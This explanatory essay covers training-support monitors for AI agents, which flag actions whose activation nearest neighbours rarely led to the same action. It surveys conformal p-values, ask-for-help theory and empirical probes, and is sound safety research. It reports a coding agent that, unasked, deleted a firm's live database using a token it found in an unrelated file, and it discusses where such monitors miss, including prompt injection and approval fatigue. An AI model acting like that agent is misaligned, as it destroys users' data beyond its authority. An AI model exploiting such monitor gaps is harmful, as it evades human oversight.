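# Using closeness to training examples to flag an AI agent's unwarranted actions

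## What training support is and what it might say about an action

An AI agent is a program in which a trained neural network, often a language model, chooses actions and carries them out through software tools or a robot's motors. Training support is the degree to which training examples with internal states similar to the current one led to the same action. A monitor can measure it when the agent commits to an action, by comparing the network's internal state with states recorded on its training examples. If few similar examples led to the action the agent is about to take, the monitor can stop the action or refer it to a person. The aim is to catch unwarranted actions, which are those that the agent's instructions, authority and evidence do not justify, whether or not harm follows. Measuring support takes little more than counting and comparing, but it is much harder to determine whether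 weak support is a good sign of an unwarranted action.

### A deletion nobody asked for

On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent was working in a staging environment, a test version of the software, when it ran into a credential problem. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) quotes the founder, Jeremy Crane, as saying that the agent tried "entirely on its own initiative" to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a virtual disk, at the cloud provider Railway. It used an API token, a digital key that lets one program give commands to another, which it had found in an unrelated file. The volume held customer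 data. The deletion took about nine seconds and seemed to have erased the volume's backups too.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's own account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The token was genuine and gave access to everything in the customer's account, so Railway's servers ran the command as they would have for an ordinary deployment script. Railway gave people who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to undo it, but only extended this window to programs after the incident. Abdelwahab writes that the agent "wasn't told to delete a database". It had treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing something else. Railway recovered the data from separate disaster backups within half an hour of its chief executive contacting Crane.

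The deletion was unwarranted because it had no basis in the task, and the recovery does not change that. The usual safeguard, a permissions check, did not stop it because the key was valid and the command well formed. When Crane later asked for an explanation, the agent wrote apologetically that it had guessed instead of verifying. Live Science cautions against reading this as insight, because a model generates such text from patterns in its training data and the current conversation. The network's activations at the moment of the call would be a more direct record, but neither Crane nor Railway has described them, so it remains unknown whether this deletion had weak training support. It may well have had plenty, because deleting a broken test resource and recreating it is a common way to clear an error, and a coding agent has probably been trained on many examples of it.

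### From activations to a p-value

A simpler, invented case helps show the parts of such a monitor. An agent manages a firm's cloud storage. It can list, enlarge, copy and delete volumes, and it can send a question to an administrator. An employee has asked it to reduce the storage bill. The agent has found a volume that no server is using and is about to delete it.

The model inside the agent is a neural network, which processes its input in a series of steps called layers. The input is text, cut into short pieces (tokens), and the network represents each token as a long list of numbers, or vector. Each layer takes the vectors from the layer before and computes new ones, whose numbers are the network's activations. In *How to know when machine learning does not know*, Papernot and Frosst compare each layer's output to a snapshot of the network's processing, with later snapshots holding more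 abstract information. In a network that recognizes objects, early layers typically detect shapes and colours, and later layers combine these into parts of objects.

The decision state is the vector of activations that a monitor reads when the agent commits to an action. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, read such a vector in seven language models that had to decide whether to fetch a web page. They read it at the last input token, when the model has processed the whole request but before it writes anything, including any part of a tool call. They also tested whether these vectors affect the decision. From one set of requests, they estimated a direction that separates requests for a harmful operation from the same requests with the operation neutralized. They then removed that direction from the models' activations on held-out requests. In four of the seven models,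 this changed the rate of tool calls more than removing a random direction did. The internal state at that point therefore affects the action in some models, though one direction captures only part of what drives the action.

Two decision states are similar if the distance between their vectors is small. The most familiar measure is the straight-line distance

d(a, b) = √[(a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (aₙ − bₙ)²].

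The Euclidean distance between the vectors (1, 2) and (4, 6) is √(9 + 16) = 5. Real decision states contain thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same. Another common measure, cosine similarity, compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths.

The developers build the storage agent's reference set by running the network on past examples and storing each decision state with the action that followed it. When the agent is about to delete the volume, the monitor finds the k stored states closest to the new one, its nearest neighbours, and checks which actions followed them. If k is 10 and nine neighbours led to a deletion, the pending deletion has strong training support. If only three did, and the other seven led to a copy or a question to the administrator, support is weak.

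A nonconformity score turns this into a number that grows as a decision fits the reference set less well. The simplest version counts the neighbours that led to a different action: 1 in the well-supported case, 7 in the poorly supported one. On its own, a 7 is hard to interpret. Perhaps the agent's work is so varied that scores of 7 turn up every day. To find out, the developers set aside a calibration set, which consists of decisions that appear in neither the training data nor the reference set and whose scores show what is normal. Say there are 20 of them, with these scores:

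0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 7, 9

The empirical p-value of a new decision is the share of calibration scores at least as large as its own score. The pending deletion scores 7, and two of the twenty calibration scores (7 and 9) are at least that large, so its p-value is 2/20 = 0.10. A deletion with a score of 2 would have an unremarkable p-value of 9/20 = 0.45. With only 20 calibration decisions, the p-value moves in steps of 0.05, which is too coarse to identify a one-in-a-thousand oddity. A larger calibration set gives finer steps.

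The p-value of 0.10 means that a tenth of the ordinary decisions used for calibration had support as weak as the deletion's or weaker. It does not mean that the deletion has a 10% chance of being justified. A monitor that stops every action with a p-value of 0.10 or less would have stopped two of the twenty calibration decisions. Under certain conditions, a statistical method called conformal prediction turns this observation into a guaranteed error rate. If those two decisions were warranted, stopping them would have been a false alarm. A miss is the opposite error, in which an unwarranted action goes ahead because its p-value is above the threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. The calibration scores alone can't be used to estimate how many misses to expect, because they come from ordinary decisions, few if any of which were unwarranted.

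The idea goes back to *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018), which proposed for image classifiers that "any credible classification must be supported by evidence from the training data". Papernot and McDaniel's algorithm counts the disagreeing neighbours at every layer of the network. They designed it mainly to detect adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. For an agent, the action takes the place of the image's label.

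### Familiarity, support and warrant

There are three separate questions to ask about an agent's action: whether the decision state is unfamiliar, whether the action is unsupported in that state, and whether the action is unwarranted. An action that looks unusual may still be warranted.

Familiarity depends only on the state, not on what the agent is about to do in it. A monitor can measure it as the distance to the nearest stored states. This is close to the well-studied task of detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are inputs drawn from a different distribution than the training data. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) describes the usual method, which is to compute a score that grows as the input becomes less like the training data and reject the input if the score reaches a threshold. The method rejects these inputs because a network works well when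 it interpolates between training examples but is "basically guessing" when it has to go beyond them, and Valdenegro-Toro considers failure almost guaranteed in that case.

That is too pessimistic for some kinds of novelty. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, distinguish covariate shifts, where the input looks different but the right answer stays the same, from semantic shifts, where the input belongs to a class the network never learned. If the firm opens an office in Lisbon and its volumes get Portuguese names, the storage agent faces a covariate shift and may cope well. The shift is semantic if the firm starts to use a type of storage that none of the agent's commands suit, and then every action except asking may be wrong.

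A second difficulty with familiarity is that a new situation may not produce a new internal state. Li and colleagues trained an image network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network had never needed to tell dogs from cats, and its activations for the two overlapped heavily. A detector based on distance had an AUROC of 0.537. The AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a random dog a higher score than a random image of the familiar kinds, so 0.5 would be chance. A storage agent that never had to distinguish a forgotten disk from a deliberately preserved one could likewise have similar activations for both.

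Support compares actions as well as states, so it can be low when the state is familiar or high when it is not. For example, the storage agent may be about to delete an unused volume of a kind it has met hundreds of times, but without making a copy first, as it always did in the neighbouring examples. An OOD detector that checks only the state would miss this, while a count of the neighbours' actions would catch it. But the count can also mislead, because every state has ten nearest neighbours, even if all ten are far away. If these distant examples happen to be deletions, the count indicates full support for deleting in a situation unlike anything in the reference set. A monitor that relies on the count alone therefore needs some limit on how far away a neighbour may be.

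Whether an action is warranted depends on what the user asked for, what the agent has permission to do and what it has found out. *Agent Safety From Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) describes an agent whose user wants it to reconcile an invoice. The agent pays the right vendor the right amount, although the user authorized only a review. Every message in the exchange looks harmless on its own. The same payment would be fine if the user had asked for it, so inspecting the payment command can't settle whether the payment was warranted.

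A network's activations do seem to contain some of the information that matters for warrant. Jiao and Anderson took pairs of recorded agent runs, one safe and one unsafe, with identical messages and an identical final action. The runs differed only in how much information the description of the called tool contained. The output scores of three guard models, which are language models trained to label content as safe or unsafe, ranked the unsafe run above the safe one no more often than chance. But a direction estimated from the same models' activations ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly, and up to 98% in general-purpose language models. When the researchers instead altered the description of a tool that the agent never called, which should not affect safety, the ranking fell to near chance.

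This is a good reason to look inside the network, but weaker evidence for training support. Jiao and Anderson used examples labelled safe and unsafe to find their direction, whereas a count of neighbours uses no such labels. Their signal also carried over only partly to new kinds of cases. The best version of their detector had a macro-F1 (a measure of accuracy that weights the safe and unsafe classes equally) of 86.2 out of 100 when its training data included runs from all six of their benchmarks. When they left out each benchmark in turn and tested on it, the figure was 65.7, not far above the 61.1 of the best existing guard.

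### Four combinations

An action can have support or warrant without the other. The table shows the storage agent about to delete a volume under each of the four combinations of the two. The monitor checks ten neighbours and raises an alarm when support is weak.

| | What the agent is about to delete | What happened in the ten nearest examples | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported and warranted | A test disk 45 days old; company policy is to delete test disks after 30 days | Nine deletions | No alarm, correctly |
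| Unsupported and unwarranted | The disk with the firm's customer orders, after a login error during a request to enlarge it | Ten retries or questions to the administrator | Alarm, correctly |
| Supported but unwarranted | An unused disk labelled as an archive that the finance department is keeping for a tax audit | Nine deletions of unused disks | Miss |
| Unsupported but warranted | A disk in active use, because a court has ordered the firm to erase it and the administrator has approved | Ten refusals or questions to the administrator | False alarm |

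Deleting the finance archive repeats a mistake from the agent's training examples. The people who produced those examples treated unused disks as unneeded, which was harmless for the disks they were handling. The agent learned to do the same, and the reference set now contains hundreds of such examples. Adding more would only make the deletion look better supported.

Such a mistake can also arise in other ways. Valdenegro-Toro points out that training data can be labelled wrongly, and that a network may consistently get some of its own training examples wrong. In the second case, whether the monitor can catch the mistake depends on which actions the developers stored in the reference set. Suppose the training examples correctly show that the agent should ask before deleting an archive, but the trained agent deletes archives anyway. If the reference set stores the demonstrated actions, the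 neighbours will show the agent asking first, and the monitor can catch the deletion. If it stores what the trained agent does on those examples, the neighbours will also be deletions, and the monitor will let the action pass. An attacker could also plant bad examples in the training data. Papernot and Frosst suggest that nearest neighbours could help trace a wrong prediction back to the planted examples, but only after the damage is done and somebody knows that the prediction was wrong.

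The court-ordered erasure is a sound but new action. Papernot and McDaniel leave little room for such actions, because they hold that an input must be ambiguous or adversarial if it lacks credibility, their term for a low p-value of the predicted label. Papernot and Frosst accept that an input may lie outside the training data either because someone has manipulated it or because it is a legitimate situation that nobody foresaw. Such situations may be rare for a classifier of traffic signs, but a firm that buys a general-purpose agent will deliberately give it new kinds of work, and a correct response to a new kind of work can look as unsupported as a blunder. The erasure and the deletion of the customer orders both have a nonconformity score of 10, so an administrator who receives both alarms has to read the court order and the original request to find out which deletion should go ahead.

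## When similarity to past cases justifies an action

A count of neighbours describes other cases. Using it to judge whether the storage agent should delete this volume assumes that an action that was right in one state is nearly right in similar states. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) states this assumption, called local generalization, as an inequality and uses it to prove when an agent can act alone and when it has to ask.

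### The loss from borrowing an action

In the model, an agent faces a long series of decisions. At each step it observes its situation, x, and either chooses an action or asks a mentor to show what they would do. The payoff μ(x, a) is the probability that action a avoids a catastrophe in situation x. A catastrophe is any irreparable harm, even a local one such as a serious medical error. The agent never observes these payoffs, because in real life we can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

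Write π(x) for the mentor's action in x. Local generalization holds if there is a constant L such that, for any two situations x and x′,

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L · d(x, x′),

where d is the straight-line distance. Both payoffs on the left are for situation x. One is for the action the mentor would take there, and the other is for the action the mentor would take in x′, borrowed for use in x. The loss from borrowing is therefore at most L times the distance. Say L is 2, the situations are 0.01 apart, and the mentor's own action in x has a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe. The borrowed action then has a chance of at least 97.9%.

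If the mentor would do the same thing in both situations, the left side is zero and the inequality holds at any distance. The inequality restricts only pairs of situations where the mentor would act differently, and it requires the difference to matter less the closer the situations are. For example, a mentor who deletes test disks after 30 days would keep a disk 29.9 days old and delete one 30.1 days old, but deleting the younger disk too would do hardly any harm.

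Plaut and colleagues show that the inequality follows from a more familiar condition, Lipschitz continuity, if the mentor always picks the best action. Under this condition, the payoff of any fixed action changes by at most L per unit of distance. The mentor's action for x′ therefore loses at most L times the distance in payoff when it is used in x. In x′, that action is at least as good as the one the mentor prefers in x, whose own payoff differs between x′ and x by at most L times the distance. So in x, the payoff of the mentor's action for x′ is within 2L times the distance of the best action's payoff.

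An action can be unwarranted without risking irreparable harm, so the payoff in this model does not yet measure whether an action is warranted. But the proofs work for any payoff between 0 and 1 that satisfies the inequality, so one can set it to 1 for warranted actions and 0 for unwarranted ones. The inequality then becomes a more demanding assumption. If the mentor's actions are always warranted and two states are closer than 1/L, the loss from using the mentor's action from one state in the other must be less than 1. Since the loss can only be 0 or 1, it is 0, and the borrowed action is warranted too. States in which the mentor deletes must therefore lie at least 1/L away from any state in which deletion is unwarranted. A monitor that allows an action because close past cases support it relies on this gap.

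A large distance from past cases removes one reason to act, but it does not by itself show that the action is unwarranted. As the distance grows, the limit on the possible loss rises until it no longer rules out even huge losses, yet the action borrowed from a past case may still be good. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) illustrates this with an agent that has no mentor and can only follow its usual policy or do nothing. Doing nothing earns 0. Acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance from a familiar situation. If all inputs are a distance T from that situation, acting might earn 1 every time, or it might earn 1 − LT, which is a huge loss when T is large. The agent can find out which only by acting, and Liaw and Plaut prove that no algorithm can guarantee good results in both cases.

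### Act near an endorsed case, otherwise ask

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, turn the assumption into a rule. They start from a default algorithm, which can be any suitable learning method that would do well if no mistake were irreparable, and add a check before each action:

1. The default algorithm proposes an action for the current state.
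2. The agent looks through its record of states in which the mentor has shown it what to do. It considers only those where the mentor took the action now proposed, and finds the nearest.
3. If that state is within a threshold distance ε, the agent takes the proposed action.
4. If it is farther away, or there is no such state, the agent asks the mentor, does what the mentor would do, and adds the state and the mentor's action to the record.

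Suppose the storage agent uses a threshold of 0.05 and the default algorithm proposes a deletion. The nearest state in the record is 0.02 away, but there the mentor made a copy. The nearest state in which the mentor deleted something is 0.40 away, so the agent asks the mentor. If it had compared only the states, it would have treated the situation as familiar and deleted the volume, even though the mentor had not deleted anything in any nearby state on record.

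For the same reason, the proof depends on matching the action. If x′ is the nearest matching state, the proposed action is the mentor's action for x′, so the inequality applies to it and the loss is at most L · ε. Without the match, the inequality would limit the loss from making a copy but not the loss from deleting.

A check on states alone can still help decide which states an expert should label. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses one after each training episode. The learner requests a label for a state if the K-th nearest state in the expert's data is more than a set distance away. This directs the expert's effort to sparsely covered regions, but it does not test whether a particular action may go ahead.

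In Plaut and colleagues' rule, the record contains only the mentor's actions, so an agent's mistake at the edge of the threshold can't be used to justify another slightly farther out. The rule needs only one close match, whereas the monitor in the earlier example counted ten neighbours. One match would be enough if local generalization held for every pair of states and the mentor were reliable. Counting several neighbours gives some protection when a stored example is wrong or a distance is misleading.

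### What the agent can guarantee while asking rarely

In the 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues define regret as the mentor's probability of getting through all T decisions without a catastrophe, minus the agent's. They want the expected regret to approach zero as T grows, along with the share of decisions on which the agent asks for help.

Local generalization alone does not make this possible. Plaut and colleagues prove that for any agent whose rate of asking the mentor falls to zero, some environments satisfy the inequality but still make the agent's regret approach 1. In those environments, the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe, while the mentor never does.

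To show this, they draw situations at random from the interval between 0 and 1 and cut the interval into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and the other carries a risk that is zero at the edges and highest in the middle. A coin toss decides which action is safe in each section, so asking in one section reveals nothing about the others.

Small risks add up over many decisions. Suppose L is 1 and the agent makes a million decisions across 100,000 sections and asks 10,000 questions. It then knows nothing about at least 90,000 sections, where it picks the risky action about half the time. Each such choice carries an average risk of only 1 in 400,000, but the agent makes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly one in three. With a trillion decisions, ten billion sections and 100 million questions, that chance is about 4 in a million.

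If the agent spreads its 10,000 questions evenly, nearly all of these risky choices have a matching state within 0.001, so each one looks well supported. Each does very little harm by itself, but together they are dangerous because there are so many and the agent can't learn to avoid them.

The agent can succeed if the complexity of the mentor's behaviour is limited. For two possible actions, the positive result requires that the agent know a class of policies that includes the mentor's and has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy producing every possible combination of actions. For example, a class might consist of all policies that delete a disk once it passes some age limit. For any single disk, one policy deletes it and another keeps it. But no policy deletes a 10-day-old disk and keeps a 40-day-old one, so the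 VC dimension is 1.

The situations must also come from distributions that do not concentrate too heavily on a few points. If an adversary can pick each situation exactly, the proof instead needs a finite Littlestone dimension. This is a stricter condition that even the age limits fail, because their Littlestone dimension is infinite. Under either set of conditions, the regret and the rate of asking both fall to zero.

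The 2025 paper reaches this result by multiplying the number of steps on which the proposed action differs from the mentor's by the largest possible loss on such a step. The default algorithm keeps the number of mistakes low by learning from questions it asks at random. The distance check keeps the loss from each mistake below L · ε. A smaller threshold lowers this limit, but the agent then has to ask more often because fewer states have a close enough match. Plaut and colleagues extend the result to agents that have to earn rewards in a world where they cannot start again. For these agents, they guarantee that the average shortfall per step goes to zero, though the total may still grow.

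Learnability alone isn't enough either. In the 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues consider a payoff of 1 for the mentor's action and 0 for any other, so one mistake is fatal. An agent that rarely asks the mentor cannot reliably avoid a mistake, even when the policy class has a finite VC dimension and the situations are well spread out.

A monitor on a language-model agent provides only part of this protection. Nobody has proved a limit on how often such an agent departs from what a good mentor would do, so the number of mistakes is unknown. At best, the distance check limits the loss from each action. If that limit is 1%, a hundred consecutive actions at the limit would leave only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe, even with a perfect mentor.

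### The threshold for a million decisions

Plaut and colleagues set the threshold at

ε = T^(−1/(n+1)),

where n is the number of dimensions, meaning the number of coordinates that describe a state. They also have the default algorithm ask a random question with probability T^(−1/(2n+2)) at each step. For T = 1,000,000, the formulas give these values:

| Dimensions (n) | Threshold (ε) | Chance of a random question at each step |
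|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.010 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.285 | 53% |
| 100 | 0.872 | 93% |
| 4,096 | 0.997 | 99.8% |

If all the states fit in a region 1 unit across, a threshold of 0.01 is strict. At a threshold of 0.872, almost any earlier case with the same action counts as close, but the agent still asks almost all the time. To lower the threshold to 0.1 in 100 dimensions, the agent would need to make 10^101 decisions.

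The difficulty is that the number of examples needed to cover a space multiplies with each added dimension. About ten evenly spaced points leave no part of a line of length 1 more than 0.1 from an example, but a square takes on the order of a hundred points and a cube a thousand. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that for large n their bounds are "only barely sublinear", so the number of questions grows almost as fast as the number of decisions. They also don't consider the algorithm ready for practical use.

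Developers should not copy these thresholds into a monitor. The formula is asymptotic, so it describes how the threshold should shrink as T grows but leaves out constant factors. For any fixed n, a threshold a hundred times smaller would satisfy a theorem of the same form. The formula also does not account for the scale of the activations. Multiplying every activation by ten would make all distances ten times as large but leave the threshold unchanged.

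The omitted constants can be enormous. For n = 100, the proof's limit on the number of questions contains a factor of more than 10^32, but an agent that makes a million decisions can ask at most a million questions anyway. The theorem therefore provides no usable threshold or meaningful guarantee for decision states with thousands of coordinates.

Distances between such vectors may still be useful, because the calculation allows for states that fill all the available dimensions, and real states may be much more orderly. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues, 2025) studies a question-answering system that receives each query as an embedding, a vector that a language model computes from the text. The system either guesses which answer fits or pays to ask an expert.

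They found that, in general, the system can learn which regions of the space belong to which answer only if the number of queries is at least exponential in the number of dimensions. If the queries form well-separated clusters, it needs far fewer, because it only has to estimate the centre of each cluster. In tests on real question-answering data, embeddings with more dimensions significantly reduced the combined penalty for wrong guesses and expert calls. The number of dimensions is therefore a poor guide to how hard the problem is.

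That evidence has limits for an agent that can delete databases. Réveillard and colleagues assume that a wrong guess has a fixed cost and that queries are drawn independently from a single distribution. They note that if an adversary chose the queries, any algorithm's cost would grow in proportion to the number of queries.

A monitor for an agent also has an advantage over the learner in the proofs because it can start with a reference set, while the learner starts with an empty record. Plaut and colleagues expect that an initial data set could significantly improve their bounds, because the agent would no longer have to ask questions across the whole space. A monitor's reference set could serve as this initial data set if it covers the states in which the agent will have to act.

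### Two volumes that look alike

Suppose the firm has two volumes, orders-test and orders-prod, that are the same size and age and are both idle during an outage. The mentor would delete the test volume but never the production volume, which holds the only copy of the customers' orders. The agent's decision states for the two might differ only slightly, say by 0.05. Copying the deletion to the production volume lowers the payoff from 1 to 0, so the inequality requires L to be at least 20. A threshold of 0.05 then limits the loss only to 20 × 0.05 = 1, which is no protection. A threshold of 0.0005 would reduce the limit to 0.01, but few states may have a match that close, and the agent would keep asking.

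Plaut and colleagues discuss a similar problem in medicine. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably indicate similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, an encoding that treated size as a single number might violate local generalization, but a better encoding would place the two spots far apart. The theory allows distances to be measured in any feature embedding (a representation of the situation as numbers) where the inequality holds. The agent must be able to find the distance to the nearest matching state, but it doesn't have to know the embedding or the value of L.

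That last requirement is hard to meet in practice. Some embedding will always satisfy the inequality, because one can add coordinates that encode the mentor's action and use them to place states with different actions at least 1/L apart. No loss can exceed 1, so the inequality then holds automatically. But to compute those coordinates, the agent would have to know what the mentor would do, which is what it was trying to find out. A suitable embedding is therefore useful only if the monitor can measure distances in it. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm relies on perfect distances, which they compare to having a perfect OOD detector, something nobody has built.

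A network's activations are a plausible substitute, since a network that has learned to treat test and production volumes differently must represent the difference somewhere. But if the network never learned the distinction, it may not represent it, as with the dogs and cats in Li and colleagues' experiment. The monitor would then find nearby training examples that support deleting the production volume.

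Better activations can't help if the agent never received the deciding fact. For example, the only record that the finance department needs its archive might be an email the agent hasn't opened. An abandoned disk and the archive could then produce identical states, even though only the disk should be deleted. The distance between those states would be zero, so the right side of the inequality would be zero for every L and the assumption would fail. Plaut and colleagues list total observability, the assumption that the agent can see everything relevant about its state, among the limitations of their work.

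The mentor can also be wrong. Regret measures only how much worse the agent does than its mentor, so an agent that copies a careless mentor has no regret. A mentor who causes a catastrophe once in 100,000 decisions has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of getting through a million decisions safely, so a guarantee that the agent will do nearly as well is useless. In the 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues recommend that high-stakes applications have a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggest that it may be better to avoid applications where no such mentor exists. For a monitor, the mentor is whoever or whatever produced the reference examples. Because they habitually deleted unused disks, deleting the finance archive would pass the distance check.

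An agent could also decide when to defer without measuring distances. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an agent that starts from a universal Bayesian prior, which assigns probabilities to a very broad range of environments. The agent gives control to a trusted mentor when its uncertainty makes further optimization risky. The paper proves that the agent's optimizing policy will not trigger any event with a simple description before a mentor has triggered it. This method doesn't require choosing a distance, but the agent is a theoretical ideal, and the paper leaves computable approximations to future work. Developers can already compute distances to stored examples, once they choose which examples to store and which activations to compare.

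## Choosing the examples and the internal state to compare

Developers could build a reference set from the model's pretraining text, its fine-tuning demonstrations, or a log of actions that people approved. A close match means something different for each source, and different people have access to each one.

### Where the examples come from

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next token in a huge body of text, much of it from the web, so the closest thing to an action in this text is the next token. The storage agent's decision state might be close to one from a web tutorial in which the next line deletes a volume. This match shows that the model was trained on similar text, but the tutorial's author was writing about a different machine and knew nothing about the firm. Usually, only the company that trained the model has the corpus, even if it lets anyone download the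 model.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour the developers want. For an agent, these are often recorded runs with the tool calls written out. A close match to these examples shows that the agent is doing what its developers trained it to do in such states. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, used a fine-tuning set this way for a guard model that labels prompts as safe or unsafe. They flag a prompt as unfamiliar if the guard's internal state is far from both its average state for safe training prompts and its average state for unsafe ones. They had the training set because they had trained the guard themselves.

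Outsiders can sometimes use a public set of examples instead. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) ran two other companies' models on recorded agent runs from NVIDIA's Nemotron function-calling data. These runs provide examples for comparison, though not the ones those models were trained on. Whoever selects demonstrations approves of them only as examples to learn from, and has not decided whether this firm wants its volumes deleted.

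An approval log records cases where somebody with authority over the storage saw a proposed action in its context and allowed it, so only this log contains endorsements of the actions themselves. The firm that runs the agent owns the log, but to record the decision states as well, the firm must run the model itself or get access to the activations from the provider.

The endorsement may be weak, however. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts and that their review can become habitual. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In a test reported by the blog Hyrax, people caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or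 more prompts.

At a catch rate of 13.6%, 864 of every 1,000 dangerous proposals would enter the log as approved, so the log would be hardly cleaner than the agent's raw proposals. Unlike the mentor's record in Plaut and colleagues' rule, an approval log consists of the agent's own proposals, so a wrongly approved action can make the next mistake look warranted.

Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, which suggests that they read plans more carefully than single commands. Developers could therefore give more weight to actions taken under an approved plan, or have a second person recheck a random sample of the log. They should also keep the rejections, because a user's refusal of one deletion is good evidence that similar deletions are unwarranted.

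### Storing and searching the states

If a layer's vector has 4,096 numbers of two bytes each, one decision state takes 8,192 bytes. A million of these states take about 8.2 GB per layer, which fits in the memory of an ordinary server, and storing 32 layers would take about 262 GB. Storing one state per token for a pretraining corpus of 15 trillion tokens would take about 123 petabytes for a single layer, 15 million times as much as for the million decisions.

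The simplest search compares the new state with every stored one. A processor that reads two terabytes per second from memory can scan 8.2 GB in about 4 milliseconds, which is fast enough to check every action. At the same speed, reading the states from the pretraining corpus once would take 17 hours.

Approximate nearest-neighbour search saves time by skipping most of the stored states. One common method sorts a million states into 1,000 groups of about 1,000 and computes the centre of each group. For a new decision, the software compares the state with the 1,000 centres and then searches only the ten groups with the nearest centres. That takes about 11,000 comparisons instead of a million, but the search can miss a true neighbour that lies just inside a group it skipped. Searching more groups finds more of the true neighbours but takes longer.

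Developers can search for neighbours with an existing library such as Faiss, which offers both exact and approximate search. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) used it to find neighbours among language-model states in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*. To measure how often an approximate search misses neighbours, developers can also run an exact search on a few thousand decisions and compare the results. They should use the same search for the calibration set as for new decisions. If they used exact search for the calibration set and approximate search for new decisions, missed neighbours would make the new decisions look less supported than the calibration decisions.

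### Before or during the tool call

An agent writes a tool call one token at a time, and the call doesn't affect the volume until the surrounding software executes it. A monitor can therefore read the agent's internal state before the agent starts writing the call or at any point up to the closing bracket.

An agent's internal state before a tool call already contains a good deal of information about whether it needs the tool. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) had six models answer questions without tools and recorded where they failed. A linear classifier predicted these failures from the models' internal states at the last input token, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96.

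Predicting which tool the agent will call is closer to what the monitor has to do. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) averaged the states at the last prompt token over two or three example requests for each tool, then matched each new request to the tool with the closest average. This often identified the right tool, but so did a text encoder that received only the request. On a benchmark with ten similar tools, the encoder was right 75% of the time, compared with 43% to 77% for the closest average, depending on the model. Closeness between such states may therefore reflect the topic of the request more than the agent's next action.

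In *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, Sinha (2026) distinguished an agent's exposure to an attack from its response in a security test. The agent read emails or other content in which an attacker had planted instructions. It made an unsafe tool call in 141 runs, and in 99 it read the planted text but behaved safely. Another 40 runs contained no attack. Sinha first classified the agent's internal states by whether they were closer to the average state in unsafe runs or the average in all other runs. This separated attacked but safe runs from clean ones perfectly (AUROC 1.000), but the AUROC was only 0.672 for predicting, before the tool call, which attacked runs would turn unsafe.

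When Sinha computed the averages from attacked runs alone, the figure rose to 0.763, and a linear classifier trained on the same runs reached 0.853. A classifier that used only word frequencies in the visible text did equally well, at 0.855. Plain nearest-neighbour search isn't trained to favour differences relevant to the action, so the neighbours of a hijacked decision may be other runs with planted text, whatever the agent did in them. Developers should therefore also try a text encoder on their own data. If it finds equally useful neighbours, reading activations may not be worth the extra work.

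Other researchers read the state during the call. Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, used the state at the call's last token to train linear classifiers to detect wrong calls. Most of these classifiers had an AUROC above 0.80. Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, joined three vectors: the state where the function name begins, the average state over the arguments and the state at the closing bracket.

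These later states also reflect which volume the agent chose, but using them to count neighbours is risky. A state at the end of the call represents the words the agent has just written, including "delete", so its nearest neighbours will tend to be other deletions and the action may look supported in almost any situation. To avoid this, the monitor can find neighbours using the state from just before the call and read the action from the finished call. If the agent reasons in writing first, the state should come from the end of that reasoning, since a state from the last token of the user's request is too early to reflect it.

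### Which layer and which tokens

At the last token before the call, the early layers may contain little of the decision. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) tested pairs of requests that differed in their verb, where one led to a tool call and the other to a text reply. The researchers copied single states from the tool-calling run into the text-reply run. In later layers, the effect on the decision shifted from the verb to the last prompt token. At layer 24, copying the state at that token produced a tool call on every held-out prompt. In a different agent task, *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) found that much of the effect on the action still came from the earlier history in the middle layers.

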